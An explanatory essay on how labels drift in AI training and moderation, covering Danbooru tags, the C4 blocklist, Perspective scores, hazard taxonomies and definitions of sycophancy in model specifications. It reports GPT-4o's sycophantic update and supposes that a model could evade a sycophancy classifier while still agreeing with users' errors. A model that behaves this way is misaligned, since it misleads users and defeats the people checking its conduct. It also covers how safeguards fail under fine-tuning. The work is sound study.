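The closest real case involves pictures from Danbooru, a website where fans of anime (Japanese animation) upload and tag illustrations. *Danbooru2021*, a dataset built for machine learning, covers uploads from May 2005 to December 2021, with image numbers up to about 5 million. Developers have trained image generators on such data, so people can control what these models draw by typing Danbooru tags. This is the same principle as conditional training, applied to pictures instead of passages.

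The tags keep changing after a developer has copied them. *help:bur notice*, a help page from another image board, explains a system of "bulk update requests". A user proposes a change, and the site opens a forum topic where others can discuss it and vote. The changes affect an existing model in different ways. The last column of this table is inferred from how such models learn:

| Change | Effect on the site | Likely effect on a model trained earlier |
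|---|---|---|
| Alias | The site converts every use of one tag to another | The model still treats them as two tags, each learned from its own images |
| Implication | Adding a specific tag, such as "red bow", also adds a broader one, such as "bow" | The model may have learned "bow" from images that included too few red ones |
| Rename | Images move to a new tag, and the old name stops working | The model knows the old name and may not know the new one |
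| Update | One or more tags replace an existing tag | The model knows the original tag but may not link it to its replacements |
| Deletion | The tag disappears | The model still responds to it |

Unlike a synonym link on AO3, an alias on an image board replaces the tagger's own word. Anyone who then copies the tags gets a more consistent vocabulary but can't see which word the tagger chose.

A hobbyist's guide, *Common style tags recognized by Illustrious (and other Danbooru based models)* (2026), reports a case of usage drift. The image generator Illustrious learned the tag "anime screencap", which makes pictures look like frames from a television series. According to the guide, Danbooru renamed the tag to "anime screenshot" after the model was trained. Many people now type the new name, but according to the guide it is unclear whether it works or the model only reacts to the word "anime".

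The order of events is unconfirmed because the guide gives no date for the change, but Danbooru's tag history would show it. Anyone with the model could test the effect by generating the same set of pictures with the old tag, the new tag ("anime screenshot") and "anime" alone. If the pictures for "anime screenshot" looked like those for "anime", the new tag would have lost much of what the model learned from the old one.

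### How users and developers cope

Users of these generators need to know which tags their model has learned, not just which ones Danbooru uses today. RaidenInfinity's *NAID Tag Search (Anime v3)* describes a search tool for one NovelAI model. The tool lets people hide tags that are missing from either Danbooru or NovelAI's suggestions, which suggests that the two lists differ.

NovelAI, a company that sells access to image generators, suggests tags that the model has learned as people type. According to its user guide, a circle appears beside each tag, and the more opaque the circle, the better the model has learned the tag. An AI developer could similarly report how many training passages had each behavioral label and how reliably the label changes the output. An operator would then know, for example, that "toxic" is well supported while "manipulative" is based on very few examples.

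The guide's tag vocabulary also differs between model versions. Its aesthetic tags, which make pictures more or less pleasing, include "top aesthetic" for version 4 only and "masterpiece" for version 4.5 only. Someone who reuses an old prompt with a newer model may therefore use a tag that model was not trained on. A developer that conditions language models on labels should expect the same problem and publish a list of labels for each model.

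NovelAI's year tags suggest a way to limit drift. Adding "year 2014" to a prompt makes a picture resemble the art of 2014, although results vary from year to year, according to the guide. The model can separate the styles because the tag identifies each picture's period. Language models can use dates too. Gao and colleagues cite 2022 work in which Bhuwan Dhingra and colleagues trained models with timestamps.

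In the "deceptive" example, the developer could add a marker for the version of the definition that each labeler used. The model could then learn *p*_old and *p*_new separately, and the developer could request the new one. The marker should record when the text was labeled, not when it was written, because someone may label a 2014 article under a 2026 definition. Markers would keep the two meanings separate, but the model would still learn the new one from only 1 million passages. The idea is reasonable but still needs testing.

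Errors in the tags may be a bigger problem than changes to them. In *Volunteers wanted*, the developer of OppaiOracle, a program that tags pictures automatically, asks for help in cleaning Danbooru's data. The post argues that the same errors confuse both automatic taggers and image generators:

- **Missing tags** are the main problem. A typical picture has about 28 tags, but a careful person would give it more than 50. A model gets little or no training on things that are present but untagged.
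- **Unclear boundaries** affect tags for things that vary by degree. Users apply "long hair" and "very long hair" inconsistently to similar pictures, and aqua blurs into both blue and green.
- **Similar objects** share or swap tags. People often confuse bows, bowties, ribbons, ascots and neckties.
- **Narrow examples** distort some tags. If most pictures with a tag show the same few characters, the model learns those characters instead of the concept.

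The developer has individually cleaned about 2 million tags and set aside roughly 12,000 pictures as a reliable reference set. A model trained on this set flags pictures whose tags look wrong. The developer corrects the tags, returns to an earlier saved version of the model and trains it again on the improved data.

The project still uses a copy of the tags from 2024, which the developer plans to convert to the 2026 vocabulary after this round of cleaning. That order makes sense, because renaming a tag doesn't fix the pictures that have it by mistake. But if the 2026 vocabulary split an old tag in two, someone would still have to look at the pictures to choose between the new tags.

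In the post, the developer also estimates that a model needs at least 100 reference pictures for each of two tags it confuses before it can begin to separate them, and 500 to 600 to learn a new concept. These are one developer's working estimates for images, so they don't indicate how many passages a label such as "deceptive" needs. They do suggest that developers should collect extra examples near a disputed boundary instead of just adding more clear cases.

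Another developer asked in the replies whether to merge "very long hair" into "long hair", since this would make automatic tagging more accurate. The OppaiOracle developer preferred to follow Danbooru's definitions and keep narrow tags beneath broad ones, so that every picture tagged "red bow" is also tagged "bow". The same approach to behavioral labels would give a broad label such as "sycophancy" extra training examples from narrower ones such as "flattery".

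### Arbitrary tokens or ordinary words

A label can be a token with no previous meaning, such as a random string, or an ordinary word, such as "deceptive". Both can work. The model learns what a new token means only from the labeled passages, but for an ordinary word it also draws on the word's uses in the rest of the training text.

Gao and colleagues tested arbitrary labels by replacing each web address with a random string. The model's average score was 56.7, the same as with readable addresses. Labels that showed only which documents belonged together were evidently enough for the model to learn efficiently from the data.

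Readable labels have an advantage for steering a model in new ways. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable web address for each of their tests, such as one for an imaginary quiz site, and this raised the average score from 56.7 to 57.2. The model could presumably interpret the addresses because it had learned words such as "fact" and "quiz", whereas a new random string would have given it no information. Wikipedia's address even made text from an ordinary model less toxic, although that model had never been trained with addresses as labels.

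The same borrowing can work against a developer with a precise definition. Suppose its labelers apply "sycophantic" only when a model gives up a correct answer, while on most of the web the word means any kind of flattery. The model will learn from both uses, and the ordinary meaning will probably have more influence when labeled passages are scarce. The label's meaning could also drift without any change to the labeled data if the developer trains its next model on newer web text, where the word may have come to mean something different.

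An arbitrary token avoids this because its meaning depends only on the labelers. It is also easier to control. Korbak and colleagues could block the "bad" token by setting its probability to zero, and the model could still use the word "bad" in a sentence. If the label were the ordinary word "deceptive", blocking it would also prevent the model from discussing deception. The separate steering channel in *Steerable by Design* goes further by keeping the labels out of the text.

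New tokens make a model worse at first when a developer adds them late. Korbak and colleagues gave their new tokens a neutral starting point, close to the average of all existing tokens. Models first trained with the tokens after ordinary pretraining still became noticeably worse, both in general ability and in avoiding unwanted text, for the first 100 million tokens of further training.

People also find arbitrary labels harder to use. NovelAI replaced some of Danbooru's more cryptic tags with descriptions, so users type "peace sign" instead of "v". It did this partly because the old tags were too abstract and partly because some contained a symbol that has another function in its prompts. The change also merged two tags made of punctuation marks into "neutral face".

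A developer can train the model on a reserved token for each behavioral label, while showing labelers and operators a readable name and a written definition. If people later prefer another name, the developer can switch to it without retraining the model. A new definition still needs a new token, because reusing the old one would mix the two meanings.

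## Using labels to filter data and moderate output

Filtering, unlike conditioning, removes unwanted text. A filter can act on the training data or, after the model's release, on users' messages and the model's replies.

Mistakes in output moderation are much easier to undo than mistakes in data filtering. If an output filter blocks harmless replies, users complain and the operator can loosen it the same day, for example by switching from Qwen3Guard's strict mode to its loose one. If a data filter wrongly removes a document, nobody complains, and putting it back means training again. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) recount in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* how a filtering bug left some test questions in the training data of OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI found the bug after training had finished and, because retraining would have cost so much, analyzed the effect on the model's test scores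 instead.

After a model is released, its inputs and outputs need separate checks. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a Meta model that classifies both. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger. The question is harmless, but a reply that suggests stealing one from a zoo is criminal advice. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide also describes separate results for input and output, and warns that a refusal can still trigger a flag. An operator who counts flags without reading the replies could therefore mistake refusals for misconduct.

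### The C4 blocklist

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a collection of English web pages from April 2019 used to train T5 and other language models. To keep out offensive text, its creators dropped every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words. The list's original purpose was to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions.

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8 percent, but these contained 42 billion of 198 billion tokens, or 21 percent. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the rest about 430. A long document has more chances to include a listed word, so the blocklist probably filtered by length as well as content.

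The filter removed much text that the creators were not trying to exclude. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by wording. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

The filter also removed some people's writing far more often than others'. The researchers used a statistical model to assign each document to its most likely dialect:

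| Dialect | Share of documents the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other English | 7.2% |

Among words for identities, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. The researchers read a small sample of the removed documents and judged 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

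The dialect figures are rough because the model used to produce them was trained on tweets. African American English was already scarce before the blocklist removed any documents, and the blocklist made it scarcer. Documents in the dialect made up 0.07 percent of the final C4 dataset, and the removal rates imply a share of only about 0.11 percent beforehand.

Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to filter web data. Sap's earlier work on tweets showed that toxicity classifiers can also penalize dialect, so replacing the blocklist with a trained classifier doesn't solve the problem by itself.

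### Removing a subject

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a word list as the first step of a more recent filter with a much narrower target. The team wanted to publish a model's weights without giving users knowledge that could help with biological weapons. Anyone can retrain a published model, and earlier safeguards added after pretraining usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training. The team therefore tried to prevent the model from learning the subject at all.

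Its full pipeline has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 specialist papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the dataset. More than 90 percent pass at this point.
2. A small classifier reads the rest and removes those it scores above a threshold. It had learned from about 198,000 labeled documents, including ordinary biology texts that it was supposed to keep.

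The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training. The team then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. One used only the word list, which removed 8.42 percent of the main pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of those in a shorter final phase. Another added the classifier in the final phase, which reduced removals there to 4.96 percent because the classifier cleared almost half of the documents that the word list had caught. A developer who relies on a word list alone will probably also discard documents that a classifier would have kept, though the proportion will depend on the subject.

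Both filters worked. The models scored close to chance on the dangerous material when they had to assess possible answers one at a time. Their general abilities showed no clear decline. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with the earlier safeguards could. Harmless training on Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

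The filter couldn't stop a model from using information in its prompt, so the filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of the subject prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood both further training and supplied passages.

The same resistance is a drawback when a filter removes the wrong material. If training on 300 million tokens can't restore knowledge that a developer removed on purpose, a modest amount of extra training may not restore a dialect or a medical topic that the filter removed by accident. This is an inference, since O'Brien and colleagues didn't test accidental removals. Supplying the missing material in the prompt could help with facts, but it seems a poor substitute for having learned a dialect.

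It's also unclear how well the method would work for conduct. Specialist terms help identify biology texts, but deception appears in novels, court reports and advice on avoiding fraud, often without any telltale word. A model that never saw such texts might be worse at recognizing a lie. *Safety Pretraining* gives some reason for caution, because training only on the safest text made its model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

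Outsiders can seldom check how companies filter their data. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed public statements in 2025 and found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful text, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had tested the result.

### A toxicity score that changed

Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. Researchers commonly treat anything above 0.5 as toxic. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) checked whether the service still gave the same text the same scores as before.

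In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a well-known collection of about 100,000 text prompts that its creators had scored by September 2020. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, while only 232 changed the other way. The text was identical, so the change came entirely from the scoring service. The researchers found no announcement that would explain such large shifts.

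The updates altered published comparisons because researchers often reused old scores. HELM, a public benchmark that then covered 37 language models, scored each model's output when the model was added and kept that score. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. The main toxicity measure changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd even though its output was the same.

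Research on reducing toxicity had the same problem. One method, published a few months earlier, had a reported worst-case toxicity of 33.2 percent, but rescoring the same output gave 23.6 percent. A researcher who compared a new method's score with the published one could have seen an improvement of nearly ten points that came only from changes to the scoring service.

This was boundary drift in an automated labeler, because fewer cases counted as toxic than before. The later scores may well have been better, since Jigsaw had found in early tests that the service rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. But even if the scores improved, old and new results can't be compared. Pozzobon and colleagues asked providers to number their versions and announce changes. They also suggested that benchmark maintainers keep a control set, a form of anchor set, and rescore every model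 when the control set's scores change.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found that Perspective's problems began with its definition of toxicity. Jigsaw told users that a toxic comment was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion, but its instructions let labelers mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition. A rude joke that wouldn't make anyone leave could therefore count as toxic in the training data without meeting the published definition.

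Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to filter training data in 29 of the papers and to evaluate language models in 61. When researchers use the same service for both, the evaluation can't reveal the filter's mistakes. The experiments by Korbak and colleagues also had this weakness.

Jigsaw will run Perspective until December 31, 2026, and won't offer direct help with moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to compare new classifiers with it on those texts. After that date, they won't be able to score other texts with it unless Jigsaw releases the models, as Hartmann and colleagues have asked.

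### Hazard lists and their versions

Many newer filters sort text into a list of hazards instead of giving a single toxicity score. Meta's Llama Guard models and OpenAI's moderation service each have their own list. So does MLCommons, an industry consortium that tests AI systems for safety. All three have changed, as the treatment of hateful text shows:

| List | Number of categories | Where hateful text belongs |
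|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, 2023 | 6 | "Violence & Hate" |
| Llama Guard 2 | 11 | "Hate", with the code S9 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) and 4 | 14 | "Hate", with the code S10 |
| MLCommons, version 1.0 | 12 | "Hate" |
| OpenAI, 2022 | 5 broad areas | Hateful content |
| OpenAI, late 2023 | 11 | "Hate" and "hate/threatening" |
| OpenAI, since September 2024 | 13 | "Hate" and "hate/threatening" |

The first Llama Guard had a single category for "Violence & Hate". Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* documentation for Llama Guard 2 separates it into "Violent Crimes" and "Hate". It also widens the definition of hate by adding negative stereotypes and by naming caste, ethnicity and serious disease among the protected characteristics. A developer can't convert the old labels automatically. Someone has to reread each labeled reply, because it could belong in either new category or both.

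Old labels are easier to update when categories are merged than when they are split. Llama Guard 2 moved drug offenses, which previously had their own category, into "Non-Violent Crimes", so most old drug labels can take the new name. But the boundary may have moved, because the old definition mentioned alcohol and tobacco, while the new one's only drug examples are making and trafficking narcotics. The old weapons category was split. Unlicensed firearms were merged into "Non-Violent Crimes", and chemical and biological weapons went into a new category for indiscriminate weapons.

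The version after Llama Guard 2 added "Defamation", "Elections" and "Code Interpreter Abuse". The definition of hate stayed the same, but the new categories changed the numbering, as Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* documentation for Llama Guard 4 shows. The models report violations by code, and S10 meant self-harm in Llama Guard 2 but means hate in later versions. If an operator's software shows a crisis line whenever it receives S10, upgrading the model without updating the software would show the crisis line to people who post slurs and not to people at risk. Keeping each code's meaning the same across versions would prevent this.

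Models with the same version number can have different lists of categories. Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* page gives 13 categories for the smallest Llama Guard 3 model, following an MLCommons taxonomy, while its *Llama Guard 3 8B* page gives 14 for a larger one. The extra category, code interpreter abuse, covers models that can run code, according to NVIDIA's description of Llama Guard 4. MLCommons has since shortened its own list to 12 hazards, the number it still uses. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper on version 1.0 of its benchmark, moves election advice into "specialized advice", which also covers financial, health and legal advice.

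OpenAI's list has grown differently. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) named sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Later versions divided these areas more finely, for instance by separating threats from other hate. OpenAI added "illicit" and "illicit/violent" with its September 2024 model. A post on its developer forum, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, warned that the service returned the new categories only to developers who explicitly requested the new model. For everyone else, OpenAI's Python software showed an empty value, which a program could wrongly treat as a "no", as with blank labels in a dataset.

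These differences make it hard to compare filters. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a paper on a multilingual moderation system, maps several other lists of categories to its own. It puts OpenAI's categories for general sexual content and sexual content involving minors under the same label, "Sexual (Level 2)". This matters little when testing only whether a filter catches both, but the converted labels can't be used to find the material involving minors, which an operator may need to handle very differently. The mapping also has no equivalent for one list's "Extremist Content Promotion".

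People who find the existing lists unsuitable usually write another one. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of moderation systems, uses its own 11 categories because it considers existing lists either too detailed, with more than 50 categories, or incomplete. One of its categories, "Harmful Manipulation", describes conduct, but most entries on all these lists describe subject matter, such as weapons or sex, and none is for sycophancy. A developer can therefore borrow a hazard list to moderate topics but will have to write most of its own behavioral labels.

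### When users change their words

People may stop using a word when they know that a platform restricts it. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues (2016) studied Instagram after it restricted tags that promoted eating disorders. Users adopted altered versions of the tags, which grew more elaborate over time. The communities that used them were more active, and their posts contained more self-harm content. The study was observational, so it can't establish that the restrictions caused these differences, but it does show that a falling count for a restricted tag is poor evidence that the behavior has declined.

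Newer work suggests that this problem isn't limited to simple word lists. Julia Mendelsohn and colleagues (2023) found that harmful text could avoid toxicity detection when it used coded expressions, which seem harmless to most readers but have a second meaning for a particular group. Hartmann and colleagues accept that such changes in language justified retraining Perspective, but they object that Jigsaw did it without numbering the versions.

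This is usage drift, but linking new words to old ones, as a tag wrangler would, works less well here. Writers on AO3 generally want readers to find their stories, so they gain from the link. People avoiding a filter have a reason to abandon a word as soon as moderators link it. A longer list of filtered words also catches more innocent uses, including posts by people seeking help.

AI systems could develop a similar pattern without intending to hide anything. If a developer trains a model to avoid replies that a classifier labels sycophantic, the model may drop the lavish compliments and still agree with the user's mistakes. The Instagram evidence supports this only by analogy. Developers can test for the problem by asking people to judge whether a sample of replies that the classifier passed are sycophantic.

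### Classifiers that read the policy

A conventional classifier learns its boundary from thousands of labeled examples, not from the written rule used to label them, so changing the rule means relabeling and retraining. The first Llama Guard offered an alternative. It took a list of categories and descriptions along with the text to classify, so operators could edit the descriptions, although Meta had trained the model mainly on its own list.

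OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two openly available models that depend much more on the written rule. An operator supplies a policy and a piece of content, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before classifying the content. A gaming forum, for example, could write a policy on posts about cheating and revise it the next day without retraining the model.

The accuracy figures come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). Safety Reasoner is OpenAI's internal version of the tool:

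| Model | All policies correct | F1, OpenAI's 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

In the "all policies" test, the model receives several policies at once and scores a point only if it gets every one right. With five policies and independent errors, a score of 46.3 percent would correspond to about 86 percent accuracy on each policy. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the real figure could be higher or lower. An operator who applies many policies at once should expect the model to often get at least one wrong. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

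OpenAI reports two drawbacks to this flexibility. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and the reasoning takes too much time and computation to apply to everything on a large platform. In some of OpenAI's own launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16 percent of all computation. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that content.

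Policy-reading classifiers work well when a developer deliberately changes what a label means. If a developer decides that "sycophantic" should include unearned praise, it can add a sentence and an example to the policy. These classifiers also help with norm drift, since an operator can edit the policy to permit conduct it used to forbid. OpenAI similarly had to adapt one policy before using the 2022 dataset in its own test, because its rules had changed since people labeled the data.

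They are less reliable when usage drifts. A model that understands a policy's purpose may recognize a new insult from context, but it can't be expected to know a code word that appeared after its training, so someone still has to notice the word and add it to the policy.

Label boundaries can also still drift unintentionally. Two models can apply the same policy differently, so replacing one with the other may change the verdicts even if nobody edits the text. Hartmann and colleagues point out that operators track versions of these policies no more carefully than providers tracked versions of older classifiers. The model's written reasoning is only a partial safeguard, since OpenAI warns that it can include invented content that doesn't match the policy. Each verdict should therefore be stored with the exact policy text and the model version that applied it.

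Editing a policy may also have little effect if another classifier decides which messages reach the model that applies it. Suppose a developer extends its self-harm policy to cover a new kind of message, but the fast first classifier passes on only 30 percent of such messages. The model applying the policy can then catch at most 30 percent of them. After each policy change, the developer should test the whole sequence on new cases and, if necessary, retrain the first classifier.

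## Using labels in written specifications of behavior

A policy for a classifier covers one kind of content. Developers also write much longer documents about how a model should behave in general, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Both documents rely on words such as "honest", "objective" and "sycophantic".

### What the documents define

The October 27 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) defines seven terms near the start: "assistant", "conversation", "tool", "hidden chain-of-thought message", "token", "developer" and "user". None of them names a kind of conduct. Later sections define a few more terms, but these mostly concern procedure. For example, a later message with the same authority "supersedes" an instruction if it contradicts the instruction or makes it irrelevant.

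OpenAI defines behavioral terms more loosely. Its rule of thumb for uncertainty is that the assistant should express it whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. For side effects, it lists considerations to weigh, such as whether an action is reversible and proportionate to the goal. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls such lists "decision rubrics". Other terms depend heavily on short examples, which usually pair a good reply with a bad one near a difficult boundary. Some terms are not defined where they first appear, such as "manipulation", which the opening "red-line principles" rule out as a use of the models.

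The rule against sycophancy covers both agreement and praise. When users ask for a critique, the assistant should be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI's comments on the examples make it less clear what the label covers. In one example, a user shares a definition of the US Electoral College and calls it "kind of bad". OpenAI marks the reply "No, I think it's a great definition!" as sycophantic, even though it contradicts the user. In another, the user asks which president the assistant prefers, and OpenAI describes the reply "I like whichever president you like!" as "Not objective or helpful". Both replies break the rule, but a labeler who learned the word "sycophantic" from these comments alone would associate it with praise more than agreement.

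OpenAI writes the Model Spec primarily for people, while Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* (2026) primarily for Claude itself. The constitution is over 35,000 tokens long, according to Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026). Anthropic uses human words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" in it because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default. The constitution is more precise about deception, specifying that it includes creating a false impression through technically true statements or selective emphasis, which the label alone would leave unclear.

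A developer doesn't control what the terms in a written specification come to mean, and the same is true of ordinary words used as training labels. "Sycophancy", for example, has spread far in a few years.

### How "sycophancy" grew

Ethan Perez and colleagues used "sycophancy" in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) to mean a model's tendency to repeat a user's views back to them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested several forms of it, including giving up a correct answer when challenged and adjusting feedback to suit the user. One of their main findings, quoted in Thrive Global's *The High Cost of AI Flattery*, was that people and the models trained to predict human preferences sometimes chose well-written sycophantic answers over correct ones.

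OpenAI added the word "sycophantic" to its rules later. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the default behaviors of May 2024, which included "Assume an objective point of view" but had no heading on sycophancy. By February 2025, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the defaults included "Don't be sycophantic", which users could override. That version already had the "sounding board" wording, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. It also had the example about presidents and one about a haiku, in which the bad reply praises the poem without mentioning that it departs from the 5-7-5 syllable pattern.

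On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI first described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". A week after the release, its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. A reply can do those last three things without praising anyone or abandoning a correct answer.

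The October 2025 version of the Model Spec kept the "sounding board" wording but covered some related conduct in another section. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the section on self-harm now included signs of delusions and mania, with examples of how to acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing false beliefs. Others have used "sycophancy" for the same failure. A study quoted by TIME concluded that chatbots encourage delusional thinking, "likely due to their sycophancy". Someone who searched the Model Spec only for that word could miss the new cases.

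What counts as sycophancy has continued to change. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that politeness should stop short of white lies that could amount to sycophancy. An update on August 18, 2026 clarified how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant because accepting a user's false premise is an easy way to be agreeable. Outside OpenAI, research on "social sycophancy" has extended the word to advice about personal conflicts, where there may be no correct answer to abandon.

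### The same replies under different definitions

The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* defines sycophancy as flattering, validating or agreeing with users even when doing so may be inaccurate or harmful. A developer could reasonably choose that definition or a much narrower one, and the choice affects the model's score.

Suppose a developer reviews 1,000 replies. In 20 of them, the model gives up a correct answer. Another 50 praise weak work, and another 30 encourage a rash decision made in anger. These invented numbers give three different scores:

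| What counts as sycophancy | Replies counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | 20 | 2% |
| The above, plus undeserved praise | 70 | 7% |
| All of the above, plus encouraging rash decisions | 100 | 10% |

If the developer then stops the model from giving up correct answers, the score under the narrow definition falls to zero, but the score under the widest definition only falls to 8 percent, which is still most of its original value.

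Published figures also depend on how a label is defined. In May 2026, Willison quoted Anthropic's finding that 9 percent of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance included sycophantic behavior. The share was 25 percent for conversations about relationships and 38 percent for those about spirituality. A test that counted only abandoned correct answers would detect little sycophancy in conversations about spirituality, so these figures can't be compared with scores from factual quizzes.

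Comparisons between models can have a similar problem. OpenAI tests its models against scenarios based on the Model Spec, and newer models comply more often. OpenAI attributes this partly to real improvement, but it also expected some increase because the Model Spec had changed since it trained the older models, which are therefore graded on rules that didn't exist at the time.

### Stress-testing the Model Spec

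Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for unclear rules by finding requests that models handled differently. They started with 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and then:

1. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had three models write user requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair.
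2. They added versions in which the user clearly favored one side. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios after they removed refusals and incomplete attempts.
3. They collected replies from 12 models: five each from Anthropic and OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI.
4. Another model scored how strongly each reply favored each value, from 0 (extremely opposed) to 6 (extremely in favor).

For each of a scenario's two values, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores, and they used the larger one as the scenario's disagreement score. They treated 1.5 or more as high, a level that requires at least two models to differ by three points or more, the distance from neutral to an extreme. In a subset of about 300,000 scenarios, more than 220,000 showed significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and more than 70,000 showed substantial disagreement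 across most models.

Disagreement between companies' models may simply reflect different goals. Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked whether OpenAI's five models followed OpenAI's own Model Spec. Three models from different companies graded each reply as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. In this table, a reply failed if most graders chose either of the last two:

| Sample of 1,000 scenarios | All five models passed | At least one failed | All five failed |
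|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most because if five quite different replies all fail, the rules may conflict or leave no clearly acceptable answer. In some scenarios, helping risked breaking a safety rule, while refusing broke the rule to "assume best intentions". But even in the third sample, at least one model passed about 95 percent of the time, so most disagreement didn't show that the rules were impossible to follow. The researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult, so these aren't failure rates for everyday use.

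The graders often disagreed too. Across 5,000 replies, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 percent and OpenAI's o3 35.5 percent. Pairs of graders agreed on 68 to 77 percent of replies, but they would have agreed on about half by flagging at random at the same rates. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

This makes the results sensitive to how the graders' votes are counted. Among the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed most, all five models failed in 9.7 percent when it took a majority of graders to fail a reply, and in 49.4 percent when one grader's objection was enough.

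### What disagreement says about a term

Zhang and colleagues read examples of the graders' disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations, not mistakes. In one, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The reply contained no false statements, so o3 passed it. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out well-established theories made it less factual. The graders had the same rules but disagreed about whether "factual" covers omissions.

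The word "objective" caused similar trouble. When a user asked about charging different prices in regions with different incomes, one OpenAI model emphasized fairness and another the market. The graders found that both broke the rule to "assume an objective point of view". Zhang and colleagues argue that a truly neutral position may not exist on such questions. If so, a longer definition of "objective" would not be enough, and OpenAI would need to say what a model should do when every answer favors some value.

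Agreement doesn't prove that a term is clear either. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec also included an instruction to present perspectives from across the spectrum of opinion. In another scenario, all the models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered nothing, but every reply passed under rules that specified what to refuse without defining a good refusal.

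A developer can test whether a missing definition is causing graders to disagree by adding one to the specification and having the same graders judge the same replies again. If agreement rises on the disputed cases but stays the same elsewhere, the missing definition was probably a cause. If it doesn't rise, the rules may conflict, or the graders may interpret the term the same way but give it different weight. The developer should also have people grade a sample, because several models could agree on a reading that people would reject.

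### How definitions enter training

Publishing a definition doesn't teach it to a model. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, including to create synthetic data and rank replies. In late 2025, before Anthropic published the document, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a version of it. The text wasn't in the model's instructions, according to Willison, so it had evidently been learned in training.

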